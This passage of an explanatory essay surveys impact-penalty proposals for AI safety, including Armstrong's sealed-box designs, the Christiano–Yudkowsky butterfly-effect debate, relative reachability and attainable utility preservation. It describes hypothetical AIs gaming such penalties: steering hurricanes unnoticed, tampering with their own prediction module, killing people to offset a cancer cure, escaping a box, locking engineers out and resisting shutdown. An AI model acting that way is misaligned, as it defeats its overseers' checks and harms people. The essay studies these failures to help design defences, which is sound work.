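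Comparing only general features of the two distributions, such as their variance, is enough to detect the manipulative agent in the original market example. If a rise counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance is 0.25 without the agent, about 0.25 with the harmless one and about 0.01 with the manipulative one. But comparing variances misses the reversal described earlier, in which an agent moves a market's chance of rising from 1% to 99%, because the variance is the same at both probabilities.

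Armstrong's 2012 post contains a possible remedy. The designer assigns a weight to every world, multiplies both distributions by these weights, rescales each to sum to 1, and compares the shapes again. Suppose worlds where the market rises have a weight of 99 and all others have a weight of 1. The no-agent distribution then gives the market a 50% chance of rising, with a variance of 0.25. The distribution with the agent gives it a 99.99% chance, with a variance of about 0.0001, so comparing the shapes now reveals the reversal.

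Armstrong and Levinstein note that many such features depend on how the designer defines the distance between worlds, and hope that the two distributions will look alike under a wide variety of natural definitions. But the weights exposed the reversal only because they treated rising markets differently from falling ones. To catch an agent that tampers with the steel industry, the designer would need weights that depend on steel. So choosing the weights involves much the same decisions as choosing the variables for a list of twenty billion questions.

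## Handling consequences that cannot be predicted

Almost anything an agent does will eventually change things that people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which disturbs the air, alters the weather and delays a conception by a few seconds. A different person is born, and later history changes. Coarse-graining does not remove such effects, so the penalty must somehow exclude them but still count a storm that the agent causes on purpose.

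### An election decided by breakfast

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The consequence is large, but they argue that the AI's impact should still count as low because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They count only changes that someone who knew X could have predicted in advance.

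If the AI has no idea how breakfast affects the vote, it gives Alice a 0.5 probability of winning whether or not the AI is switched on, so the gap is zero. Her later victory does not change this, because the AI calculates R when it chooses the meal. Now suppose the AI has studied the voter and knows that this vote will be decisive and that apricots lead to a vote for Alice. Serving apricots then raises her probability from 0.5 to almost 1, a gap of almost 0.5. The AI could have been trying to elect her only in the second case, even though the meal and the result are the same in both.

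Knowing the voter is usually not enough for an AI to change Alice's chances of winning by much. If a million other people each vote at random, they tie with probability about 0.0008, so even complete control of one more vote can change her chances by only that much.

### The order of the subtraction

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong has the AI estimate a probability given X, then estimate it given not-X, and only then take the difference. Estimating directly how different the two futures will be goes wrong when the world is chaotic. For example, someone who suspects that running the AI will change where a hurricane strikes can conclude that the two futures differ greatly, even with no idea where the hurricane will strike in either.

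Suppose a hurricane hits a certain coast with probability 0.1 in each future, and chaos makes the two futures independent. The chance that the hurricane hits in exactly one of them is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

while the difference in probability is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Armstrong's penalty uses the second figure.

Naiff and Goel's feature-distance formula takes the expected value of the largest difference on any feature between the world with the agent and the world without it. If a feature is 1 when a hurricane hits a coast and 0 otherwise, and each world independently has a 10% chance of a hit, an agent that has no effect on that chance still scores 0.18. With twenty independent coasts, the score is about 0.98. Naiff and Goel say that a measure should consider predictable impact, but their formula counts unpredictable differences as impact. They allow the agent to estimate the features,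 but this would not fix the problem, because the agent can be confident that the futures differ without knowing how.

The formula also rewards the wrong behaviour. An agent that prevented every hurricane on the single coast would differ from the baseline with probability 0.1, so it would score better than an agent that left the weather alone. With Armstrong's order, prevention scores 0.1 and leaving the weather alone scores 0.

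Deliberate harm can also go unpenalized. In an example from Arbital, an AI reasons that it is already changing the weather as much as possible, so it might as well cause a hurricane where it wants one or destroy a target with lightning. Suppose exactly one hurricane will strike, and without the agent it is equally likely to hit any of ten coasts.

| What the agent does | Chance that a different coast is hit | Total variation distance |
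|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the air without knowing the result | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steers the hurricane to a coast it has chosen | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two agents differ only in the last column. The "Chaotic Hurricanes" case in Filan's 2019 collection *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* illustrates the danger that an AI will cause such butterfly effects on purpose.

For a single feature, a designer can fix the distance formula by subtracting the variation that would occur anyway. The corrected score is twice the expected difference between a future with the agent and one without it, minus the expected difference between two independent futures with the agent, minus the expected difference between two independent futures without it. The harmless agent then scores 2 × 0.18 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, and the agent that prevents hurricanes scores 2 × 0.1 − 0 − 0.18 = 0.02.

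### Using chaos to group worlds

Armstrong's 2013 design deliberately relies on chaos. A bomb destroys the contents of a box after an hour, and the box is surrounded by a large mass of antimatter gas in chaotic motion, which is meant to scramble small differences. To work out how a paperclip in the box affects the world after the explosion, the AI would have to solve the gas's chaotic equations with exact numbers, and Armstrong assumed that it could not. The gas is not meant to contain the AI. He assumed the AI could easily escape, and the box even holds machinery that it could use to take over the universe.

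The design compares worlds only within a region F of spacetime, for example everything at least two hours after the start. If w is a complete world, w_F is the part of it that lies in F. Worlds that differ only outside F have the same w_F, so the comparison treats them as one. Restricting the comparison to F therefore groups worlds without a list of variables.

This grouping would achieve little on its own, because a paperclip would still leave the particles in F in slightly different places. The method also relies on the AI being unable to tell which arrangements of particles would follow from a paperclip and which from an empty box. The AI therefore gives each arrangement nearly the same probability in both cases, so R is close to zero for a paperclip. R should be large for an AI that leaves the box and fills the universe with paperclips, since predicting that future does not require solving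 the gas's equations.

Armstrong's 2012 post has a simpler example of the same effect. Two gases are in adjacent compartments of equal size, at pressures of 1 and 3 units. Removing the partition brings the pressure to about 2, as it would if both gases had started at 2, so an AI needs only the average to predict the final pressure. Armstrong and Levinstein also regard the AI's limitations as helpful. If the AI has difficulty predicting an event, its two probabilities for that event are likely to be closer together, which helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

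The gas scrambles physical traces but not what people learn. A reader of the 2013 post pointed out that if anyone found out whether the AI had built the paperclip, that knowledge would survive the explosion and might encourage more AI research. Armstrong replied that nobody observes the AI in this version. He dropped the antimatter cloud in his November 2013 follow-up, *Reduced impact AI*.

### A sealed box for one hour

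Christiano's version, set out in the comments on the 2012 post, uses an ordinary insulated box and a shorter period. The switch event is a quantum measurement, and if the result is 0, none of the AI's actions have any effect. The AI writes its answer in a small designated piece of memory. After thirty minutes the operators shred everything else in the box, and after an hour they take out the memory and read it.

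The penalty averages over what might be happening inside the box and compares only the world outside it during that hour. The answer can still change the world a great deal, but people read it after the comparison has ended, so the AI has no reason to make it either unimportant or safe. Christiano thought that the AI could choose its answer maliciously, and he was very skeptical that anyone could prevent this. He also doubted that anyone could define the inside of the box, or the hour, in terms that an AI would apply correctly.

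### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky first objected that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use nanotechnology to force the world back onto its baseline path. Christiano replied with the one-hour box. When Yudkowsky answered that the AI's transistors would still disturb the atmosphere outside, Christiano compared the atmosphere to a coin. What he does today may affect how a coin lands tomorrow, but it does not significantly change the odds, even for an omniscient observer.

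Yudkowsky then asked for something concrete and gave a hypothetical example. Someone asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and the AI answers "YES". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

Christiano replied that the sneeze may have prevented the hurricane without changing its probability. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR ("exclusive or") of a million small events, so that it happens only if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event would then always change the outcome, but knowing about one event is almost no help to a forecaster who is unsure about the others.

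Suppose there are n independent events, each with probability p. Learning whether one of them happened changes the hurricane's probability by

(1 − 2p)ⁿ⁻¹,

the gap between its probability if that event happened and its probability if it did not. The table uses p = 0.01, so the forecaster is already 99% sure about each event.

| Number of events | Hurricane's probability if one chosen event does not happen | If it happens | Gap |
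|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.432 | 0.568 | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | just under 0.5 | just over 0.5 | under 2 in 10⁹ |

With a million events, the gap is about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷⁴.

Another commenter, wedrifid, answered that Christiano's claim "just isn't true". In Yudkowsky's story, the laws of physics produce a hurricane if the person does not sneeze and no hurricane if the person does. According to wedrifid, the "background probability" that Christiano appealed to only reflects someone's ignorance of what will happen. Wedrifid is right that the sneeze changes the outcome, but the AI calculates R from its forecasts, and Christiano is right about those. A sneeze whose effects the AI cannot predict therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, whether or not a hurricane hits Florida.

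The two also disagreed about how much the AI would have to know for one event to be informative. Christiano said it would need nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events, while Wedrifid said any information about each of them would be enough. If the events have different probabilities, the gap is the product of |1 − 2p| over all the other events, which explains both positions. The product is exactly zero if any of those events is a fair coin, so the AI does need some information about every one. But if there are many events, the product is tiny unless almost every p is very close to 0 or 1. Christiano gave 2 to the power of minus a billion as an example, and thought it pedantic to distinguish that from zero.

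The uncertainty can come from either quantum physics or the AI's limits. Yudkowsky was skeptical of any method that worked only in a quantum universe. Christiano replied that he did not care whether the randomness was real or in the AI's mind, and cited Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem from the theory of computation. Roughly, if a computer with limited resources has some difficulty predicting each of many independent bits, it can do hardly better than chance at predicting their XOR.

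The XOR model is favourable to Christiano, because the influence of inputs is easier to detect in most other systems. In an election with a thousand other voters who choose at random, one vote changes the probability of the result by about 0.025, roughly 15 million times the gap in the XOR model with a thousand events. Christiano said he could weaken the assumption as long as the hurricane was sufficiently sensitive to many inputs. The weather two months from now probably meets that condition, since a sneeze today seems about as likely to cause a given storm as to prevent it. The weather in the next hour probably does not, but a sneeze has little effect on it anyway.

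### A chain of consequences that the AI can foresee

In wedrifid's next version of the example, someone again asks the AI whether a program halts, but this program is built so that its halting would prove a theorem. The AI works out that it does halt, and that physicists need the theorem to understand a detail of applied physics that would lead to a new technology for producing energy. From what it knows about psychology, anthropology and economics, the AI can predict the few directions that society would probably take. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because it would reveal how significant the answer is. The AI concludes that it must limit the change, and the story ends with an explosion.

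This kind of consequence remains predictable despite chaos. Chaos may determine which laboratory builds the first generator and on what day, but those details average out, and the technology is still much more likely than before. If the AI assigns the technology a probability of 0.9 within thirty years given X and 0.3 given not-X, the difference is 0.6. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that one predictable butterfly effect was enough to end the hope that every case would resemble the XOR model. His own example would have been an answer that predictably led a researcher to leave a partner, after which the AI "moves heaven and Earth" to reunite them.

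Christiano replied that in his version nobody reads the answer until the hour is over, so the new technology and the breakup fall outside the comparison. Yudkowsky asked what the penalty then added to an AI that cared only about the next hour, could output only a few bits, and sat in a computer that the operators would blow up afterwards. Christiano answered that such an AI might still break out and kill everyone within the hour to secure its reward, and that the penalty would discourage this. He called the proposal a formalization of "stay in the box". He said he had argued for so long only to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle.

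He seems to have been right on that narrower point. But the one-hour version handles foreseeable effects by leaving them out, and a penalty that covers thirty years has to handle them another way.

### Harm to unknown victims

An objection on Arbital is that counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the AI's knowledge with the world. In its example, this approach might allow an AI to release poison into the environment as long as the AI did not know who would be hurt.

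Whether the comparison detects an unpredictable harm depends partly on the variables. Suppose a poison will kill 100 people in a city of a million, and the AI cannot predict who will die. If R is the largest gap on any one variable, and the list contains only a separate variable for each resident's survival, R is 0.0001. The city's total number of deaths is much easier to predict. A normal year has about 8,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 90, so an extra 100 shifts the distribution by 1.1 standard deviations, and the total variation distance is about 0.42. A list that includes the total would therefore catch this poisoning.

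The penalty would not catch an AI that deliberately kills one person. A single extra death changes the distribution of total deaths by only about 0.004, and the AI could keep the victim's identity unpredictable by choosing at random. People would still hold the AI responsible for the death. The penalty was designed not to penalize an AI that causes one unpredictable death by disturbing the weather, and it treats this killing in much the same way.

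### Depending on the AI's own beliefs

A penalty on foreseen effects can also discourage the AI from finding things out. Suppose that, without the AI, the decisive voter would have picked a breakfast at random. While the AI does not know how the voter responds to food, either meal has a gap of zero. If it learns that apricots lead to a vote for Alice and biscuits to a vote for Bob, either meal has a gap of 0.5. The AI could avoid this penalty by tossing a coin to choose the meal, but it would be simpler not to ask about the voter. For a fixed plan, learning more about the present state of the world can raise the penalty the AI expects but, on average, cannot lower it. It would be much more worrying if an AI avoided checking whether a chemical was toxic. The AI would still have some reason to check, because it could then drop a plan that turned out to be harmful.

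At the other extreme, an AI that could predict everything would assign all its probability to one future given X and to a different one given not-X. Every action would then carry the maximum penalty, as it does when complete worlds are compared. The method works best for an AI that can foresee a takeover but not the consequences of a sneeze. Chaos may prevent even very capable systems from predicting much more than that. As the research project AI Impacts points out, chaos theory can be used to prove that certain things cannot be predicted reliably. For instance, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

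Those 20 days could still matter. In computer models of the atmosphere, researchers have found small, well-timed changes that move a hurricane's track away from a city a few days later. An AI that could find such changes in the real atmosphere could also use them to do harm. R would register this only if the AI calculated R with the same predictions it used for planning. A designer might prefer to calculate R with a deliberately weak model so that ordinary butterfly effects don't register. The AI could then steer the storm without any penalty if the hurricane's chance of hitting the chosen coast rises to 90% under the planning model but stays at 10% under the weak one.

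The AI may also change the part of itself that makes the predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had low impact too. If the designers define the AI's probabilities as the output of a particular box of hardware, the AI can physically alter the box. Even a careful definition of the probability calculation may leave out earlier processing of the AI's inputs that the calculation depends on. Naiff and Goel think an AI has a stronger incentive to tamper with a world model than with a reward signal, because a changed world model can also help it achieve goals in the real world. Christiano also conceded that defining the penalty by the AI's beliefs raises huge problems about how to access those beliefs and whether the resulting system would be stable.

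The instability comes partly from the form of the objective, U = u − μR, which is not strictly a utility function because R depends on the probabilities the AI assigns and not just on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an agent with this kind of goal will try to change that goal if it can. In his 2013 design, Armstrong assumed that the AI could not directly modify its own components. He also suggested writing the probability module's code into the definition of R. This would protect the definition from tampering, since R would always refer to that code even if the AI later used something else to make its predictions. However, if the AI later learned to predict the weather better than the fixed code could, the code would become the weak model that lets the AI steer a hurricane unnoticed.

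## Deciding which differences count

Leaving unpredictable consequences out of R removes many irrelevant differences, but an AI can predict plenty of changes that nobody minds, such as a slightly warmer server room. If the variables are poorly chosen, R can still penalize such changes and, more dangerously, miss serious ones.

### A fan, a bucket and a planet

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a spinning fan to show that whether something counts as a change depends on how the environment is described. A running fan can be described as part of a constant environment or as something that changes it all the time. Suppose the designer's variable is the angle of the blades, and the fan turns 20 times a second. If the AI's activity delays the fan's start by 0.025 seconds, the blades end up half a turn from where they would have been. Comparing forecasts removes this difference, because the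 fan turns 72,000 times in an hour, and an AI that knows its speed only to within 1% will consider every angle equally likely whether or not the AI is present. But the AI can predict the hands of a wall clock, so if a dip in the power supply makes the clock two seconds slow, a variable for the second hand will register a change that is certain but that nobody cares about.

If the designer instead records only whether the fan is running, a state where the fan cools a hospital ward falls in the same cell as one where it blows smoke into the ward.

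Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the baseline experiments with the sushi belt, described an example of Armstrong's in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, in the path of an agent that would knock it in. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but they may mind a great deal if it is special. A variable for the volume of water in the pool does not distinguish these cases. Adding a variable for the pool's salt content would protect a bucket of rare minerals, but not water that somebody has kept for sentimental reasons, because no measurement of the water itself would reveal those reasons.

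The third example shows what happens when the designer measures impact by how much matter moves. Naiff and Goel quote a case in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. By this measure, killing everyone on Earth is trivial in comparison. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all living people together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹. If impact is mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth by one millimetre counts about 12,000 times as much as moving every human body by 1,000 kilometres.

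An AI probably could not make that billion-year forecast, because planetary orbits are chaotic over such periods. But a smaller shift that it could predict would raise the same problem. Using total variation instead of displaced mass caps the orbit's contribution at 1, but it caps the deaths' contribution at 1 too. To rank the two effects correctly, the designer needs an exchange rate between kilometres and lives, which can't be derived from physics.

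### Where the agent ends

Some differences between X and not-X come from the agent running rather than from anything it decides. The designer has to say which of these belong to the agent and which belong to the world it should leave alone.

The processor and its electricity meter are easy to leave out of the comparison, but the heat is harder. If a data centre releases 100 megawatts into a river that flows at 100 cubic metres a second, the water warms by about 0.24°C, which may affect fish. Exempting "the AI's heat" also creates a loophole, since an AI that copied itself onto a million other machines could count their heat as its own. It would be safer to exempt only the heat from one named machine, up to its normal output.

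The engineers are a worse problem. They stay to watch the AI when it starts, and look for the fault or go home when it fails to start. If the variables include their movements, every run registers as a large change, but leaving the engineers out lets the AI mislead or harm them without a penalty.

This is one reason to hide whether the AI is running, as Armstrong and Levinstein would do with their sealed box. The engineers then behave the same way under X and not-X, so they can stay on the list of protected things. Drug trials similarly don't tell patients whether they have received the drug or a placebo, so their expectations cannot account for a difference between the groups. For the box to work as well as a placebo, it would have to draw the same power and give off the same heat when the AI is off, perhaps with an electric heater inside.

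Public knowledge adds to R only if it depends on the switch event. The announcement that a laboratory has built the AI comes before the signal reaches the gas, so it is part of both futures, while news that the AI ran and succeeded is part of only one. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss even the fact that the AI had done something, and that this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole development of AI. If the AI can predict such effects, every useful plan has a large R. There may then be no safe setting of μ, because the AI either does nothing or accepts a large impact.

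It is hardest to decide whether to count the projects that an AI's success inspires. Suppose rival companies invest heavily because the AI has worked. Most people would judge this differently from the AI secretly persuading them to invest, but a variable for total investment changes in both cases. The comparison could miss the secret persuasion if it leaves the variable out, but including it penalizes the AI for doing its job well. Keeping the AI secret postpones this choice only until somebody uses what it has produced.

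### Can a measure ignore human values?

Low impact is appealing because it might be simpler than human values. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, unlike a list of bad effects, and that an AI could learn this core from a manageable amount of training. But he also says that the line between an acceptable change and a bad one depends on values, so a designer who has to draw that line loses this simplicity. Somebody may still find a formula that survives years of criticism, or it may be possible to train an AI to make low-impact plans without a formula, which Yudkowsky considers much more nerve-racking.

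Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. For example, if two towns have identical pools and buckets, but people treasure the water in only one town, a formula that ignores people's attitudes gives the same penalty for the spill in both. If the penalty is low, the agent spills water that people treasure, and if it is high, the agent has to walk around every bucket in both towns and, by the same reasoning, every puddle and pile of leaves.

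The argument depends on the assumption that a useful measure must sort world states into the right buckets. A designer who only wants to stop an AI from seizing the world's steel can tolerate many sorting mistakes, as long as the agent can still do some work.

Krakovna does not think it matters much whether a measure is free of values. Designers can put human preferences into the description of the world or into the weights on different outcomes. She acknowledges that this may be no easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but she thinks people can inspect a separate low-impact term more easily than a single learned reward. Some information about human preferences is also easy to obtain. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

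### What a long list would have to achieve

Armstrong responds to the problem of values with a long, varied list. The list only indirectly protects the things people value, by preventing the AI from gaining the power to destroy them, and does not define what matters.

How well must the list work? Let *a* be the utility that a harmless plan gains over doing nothing, and *r* its penalty. Let *b* be the extra utility that a takeover would gain, and *t* the takeover's penalty. The harmless plan scores higher than both alternatives if

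b / (t − r) < μ < a / r.

The table uses the figures from the market forecast, where *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.04.

| Penalty for the harmless plan, r | Penalty for the takeover, t | Values of μ that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 to 47.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.13 to 1.40 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | None |

In the second row, irrelevant differences account for most of the takeover's penalty, but the method still works because the cap on u keeps *b* small. In the third row, irrelevant differences use up nearly all of the scale. In the last row, the takeover stays in the same cells as the harmless plan, so no value of μ can help. A list can therefore contain a lot of noise and still be useful, provided that every takeover the AI can devise stands out from the noise in the AI's own forecasts. This has to hold for every takeover, not just a typical one, because the AI will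 look for the one that stands out least.

Even a list that met this condition would miss losses that give the AI no power. An AI that deleted every digital copy of the world's family photographs might hardly change steel output, air pressure or share prices. A designer would put photographs on the list only because people value them. Armstrong's reply therefore seems strongest against an AI that takes control of industry or government, and weak against one that destroys something precious but economically unimportant.

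### Cells that any agent would choose

A designer would not need to choose the variables if every capable agent summarized the world in the same way. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is, roughly, that a wide variety of agents will learn the same concepts. The usual example is a gas, which contains an enormous number of molecules, but an observer needs only a few quantities, such as temperature, to predict its effect on distant things. If the hypothesis is true, the designer could use shared quantities like these as the entries in the world vector.

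The online post *Natural Abstraction* (2023) studies the hypothesis with a small game. An agent faces one of many possible situations, records it using one of a limited number of signals, and must choose its action from the signal alone. Deciding which situations get the same signal is a form of coarse-graining, and agents with different goals need not agree on it. In the basic game, every grouping of the situations is the best of its size for some goal. Agreement becomes possible when the agents share a world in which different actions can lead to the same outcome.

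Even then, the agreement can depend on how much the agents can record. In one of the post's examples, a situation has two unrelated features, one with four possible values and one with five. An action succeeds only if it matches the current value of one of the features, and actions matched to the first feature fail 1% of the time. An agent with four signals does best to record the first feature, whatever outcome it wants. It then succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 80% if it uses the four signals for the second feature and all values are equally likely. An agent with five signals does best to record the second feature, which always lets it succeed but groups situations in a way that has nothing in common with the first grouping. In another example from *Natural Abstraction*, all agents agree if they have four signals, disagree if they have between five and thirteen, and agree again at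 fourteen. These are constructed cases, and the post leaves open which conditions hold in realistic environments. Still, they suggest that even if a designer finds that today's systems group worlds sensibly, more capable systems might group them differently.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes the weaker claim that AI systems and people reach similar abstractions when they have similar data, training pressures and architectures, and that the similarity can disappear when any of these changes. The post compares this to how sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, while squid hunt in the same water with very different bodies.

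Its main evidence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels pictures of apples as people do, but an attacker can make changes that people barely notice and cause it to label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Researchers then trained classifiers to give consistent answers about the same picture at several resolutions, and the labels matched people's much more closely. To make one of these classifiers label a picture of a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, changes that also made the picture look more like a mountain to people. The classifiers could learn human-like concepts, but only with the right training constraint.

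One reader objected that the important pressures, to predict well and to use resources efficiently, are almost universal. That would support the stronger hypothesis for concepts such as temperature or solid objects. The toaster example is still a bad sign for a penalty, because an agent that looks for high-scoring plans with a low R is searching for cases where its variables don't match what people meant by them, much as the attacker searched for inputs that the classifier would get wrong.

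Shared concepts would also not settle how much each difference should count. Every agent that studies the solar system will probably find planetary orbits a useful summary, so orbits would be among the natural abstractions, but that wouldn't make them count for less than human lives. Agents could also agree on what a bucket and a pool are and still have no reason to keep the water in one and not the other.

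### Comparing abilities instead of states

Another approach is to compare what can still be done in each world. Krakovna argues that side effects matter because people may later want something else from the same environment. For example, someone may want to put flowers in a vase, but they can't if an agent has broken it. If the agent preserves a wide range of abilities, the designer may not have to specify which objects are valuable.

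*Relative reachability* measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state. Write reach(x, y) for the reachability of state y from state x. It is the expected value of γᴺ under the best available policy, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is therefore 1 if the agent is already in y, lower if y is far away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and S the set of all states, the penalty is

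(1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in S.

Suppose the vase is intact in half of all states, and the agent could reach each of them almost at once. If the agent breaks the vase beyond repair, the reachability of those states falls from about 1 to 0, so the penalty is about 0.5. If the agent can repair the vase perfectly in ten steps and γ is 0.99, those states keep about 90% of their reachability, and the penalty is about 0.05.

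*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner developed with colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it calculates how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. As Naiff and Goel give it, the penalty for action a is

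Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Because of the absolute value, the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. The next table uses three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Its third column counts only losses, as relative reachability does.

| Action | Attainable reward on the three goals | Losses only | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
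| Take over a computer network | 15, 15, 15 | 0 | 0.50 |

Taking over the network puts the agent in a better position to achieve every goal. A measure that counts only losses leaves out this sudden gain in power, which is what people worried about takeovers most want to prevent.

Naiff and Goel show that both measures are cases of one formula, a weighted sum of changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. In relative reachability, each goal is to reach a particular state, and all goals have equal weight. So the designer no longer chooses variables and ranges, but still chooses the goals and their weights.

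### Goals about air molecules

Krakovna doubts that using every possible state as a goal, or drawing goals at random, avoids the need to choose which differences count. She expects most of the variation in random goals to depend on things like the positions of air molecules, which people don't care about.

The vase example shows how this affects relative reachability. Suppose the description of the room also includes twenty features of the air, each randomly taking one of two values at every step. To reach one exact state, the agent now has to wait for the right combination out of about a million. With γ at 0.99, the reachability of any exact state is only about 0.0001, and the penalty for breaking the vase falls from about 0.5 to 0.00005. A larger μ would restore the size of that penalty, but permanently stopping the air from moving would then be penalized about twice as much as breaking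 the vase, because it would make almost every state unreachable.

Turner has two answers for attainable utility preservation. The first is that the auxiliary goals can refer to what the agent observes, so nobody has to describe the world in terms of molecules. Krakovna agrees that an agent with limited senses groups worlds more as people do, but such an agent may also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room. Turner's second answer is that power helps with almost any goal. An agent that takes over the world's factories also becomes better able to arrange air molecules, so the takeover would be detectable even with absurd auxiliary goals. This seems right for large gains in power, but it helps much less with the vase or the bucket, because losing either barely changes the agent's ability to achieve most random goals. Random goals therefore have about the same strengths and weaknesses as Armstrong's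 list.

Recent versions let designers supply the goals more freely. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the method to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. In the one-step version, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ] before the action − E[uᵢ] after it|,

where u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary scores between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the expectations over its beliefs about the state. This compares the expected values of chosen features, so it is closer to Armstrong's list than to a comparison of abilities. Nayebi's proofs do not require any particular scores, only that they be diverse. However, the guarantee covers only the scores that somebody has included. Nayebi also gives the off switch a separate term with a higher priority, which is a judgement that it matters more than the rest.

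*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) goes further and allows any scoring function, including ratings from a smaller AI model. The penalty can then reflect human values through the overseers, even if they differ on what is good.

### Whose abilities count

Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do. Turner used this as a stand-in for what people can do, but one can change without the other. Suppose an AI that already runs a city's water pumps changes the passwords to lock the engineers out. The AI can still do everything it could do before, so neither measure need show much change, even though the engineers have lost control of the water supply. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility preservation and of Krakovna's later method based on future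 tasks, both of which protect the agent's own options.

Measuring the agent's abilities also brings back the question of what counts as part of the agent. An agent can evade a penalty on gains in ability by building a second agent, but only if it does not control that second agent. Naiff and Goel report that this does not work against a penalty on losses, because the second agent's abilities do not replace the ones the first has lost.

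Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's abilities directly. They develop an approach that also appears in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

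log₂ Σ C(g)²,

if the designer uses the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend. A person who can certainly achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and one who can choose among only four has 2. Squaring favours reliability, so eight goals that each succeed half the time give only 1 bit. The AI then tries to increase a combined total for everyone, with extra weight on the least powerful, which makes this an objective to maximize and not a penalty on change. It does not try to learn what anybody actually wants.

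The formula mostly excludes goals about exact arrangements of air molecules, because a goal that a person has no chance of achieving adds nothing to the sum. But it still counts goals that come true by chance. Suppose the set includes a million goals like "this molecule is in the left half of the room at noon", each with a 50% chance of coming true whatever anyone does. These goals add 250,000 to the sum. Reducing a person's real choices from eight to four then lowers their measured power by about 0.00002 bits instead of 1 bit.

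The designer therefore still has to decide which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving them from how large language models represent the world and ordinary human goals. The measure would then depend on human values again, but as statistics about what people in general tend to want, so the AI would not need data about any particular person.

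## Allowing the requested result, and the problem of cancelled or hidden effects

Even if the variables ignored every trivial difference, they would still change when an AI produced the requested result. If an AI cures cancer, fewer people die, so a variable for the number of deaths changes. A strict comparison therefore favours an AI that does nothing, or one that does the job and then cancels the consequences.

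### A cure that leaves the death rate unchanged

Cancer causes about 10 million of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. An AI that found a complete cure could predict that deaths would fall by about a sixth, so its R would be large. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer, which satisfies u, and then kills enough other people to bring total deaths back to normal, which lowers R. Similarly, an AI that painted every car pink might obscure people's vision so that nobody noticed.

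If the designer exempts everything that follows from completing the task, the AI can paint the cars with self-replicating nanomachines, because their spread follows from the painting too. Exempting only acceptable consequences requires the value judgements that low impact was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky considers exempting whatever most ways of doing the task have in common, a rule that doesn't mention values. It would exempt the owner noticing the new paint, which most ways of painting a car lead to, but not the paint eating bystanders, which very few do. But the rule would also exempt a typical release of radioactivity when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, and the AI should release as little as it can.

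He also suggests a more modest use for the measure, in which the operators approve a short list of consequences and the AI reports every other large effect for them to judge. This seems workable for a familiar task like painting cars, but it gives the AI a reason to influence what the operators approve.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful offsetting by the purpose of the change being undone. An agent that opens a door on its way to the shops should close it again, because opening the door was only a means of getting there. An agent that saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt should not put it back on the belt after collecting its reward, because the purpose of the task was to keep the vase intact. Given a diagram of causes and effects, a designer could let the agent undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. That rule would forbid the extra killings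 after the cancer cure, but it would also forbid the agent from undoing the spread of the nanomachines. The rule applies only to tasks with a definite goal state, and Lindner and colleagues call offsetting an unsolved problem. They also object to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, because the agent then gains by preventing anyone from shutting it down.

### Conditioning on the message

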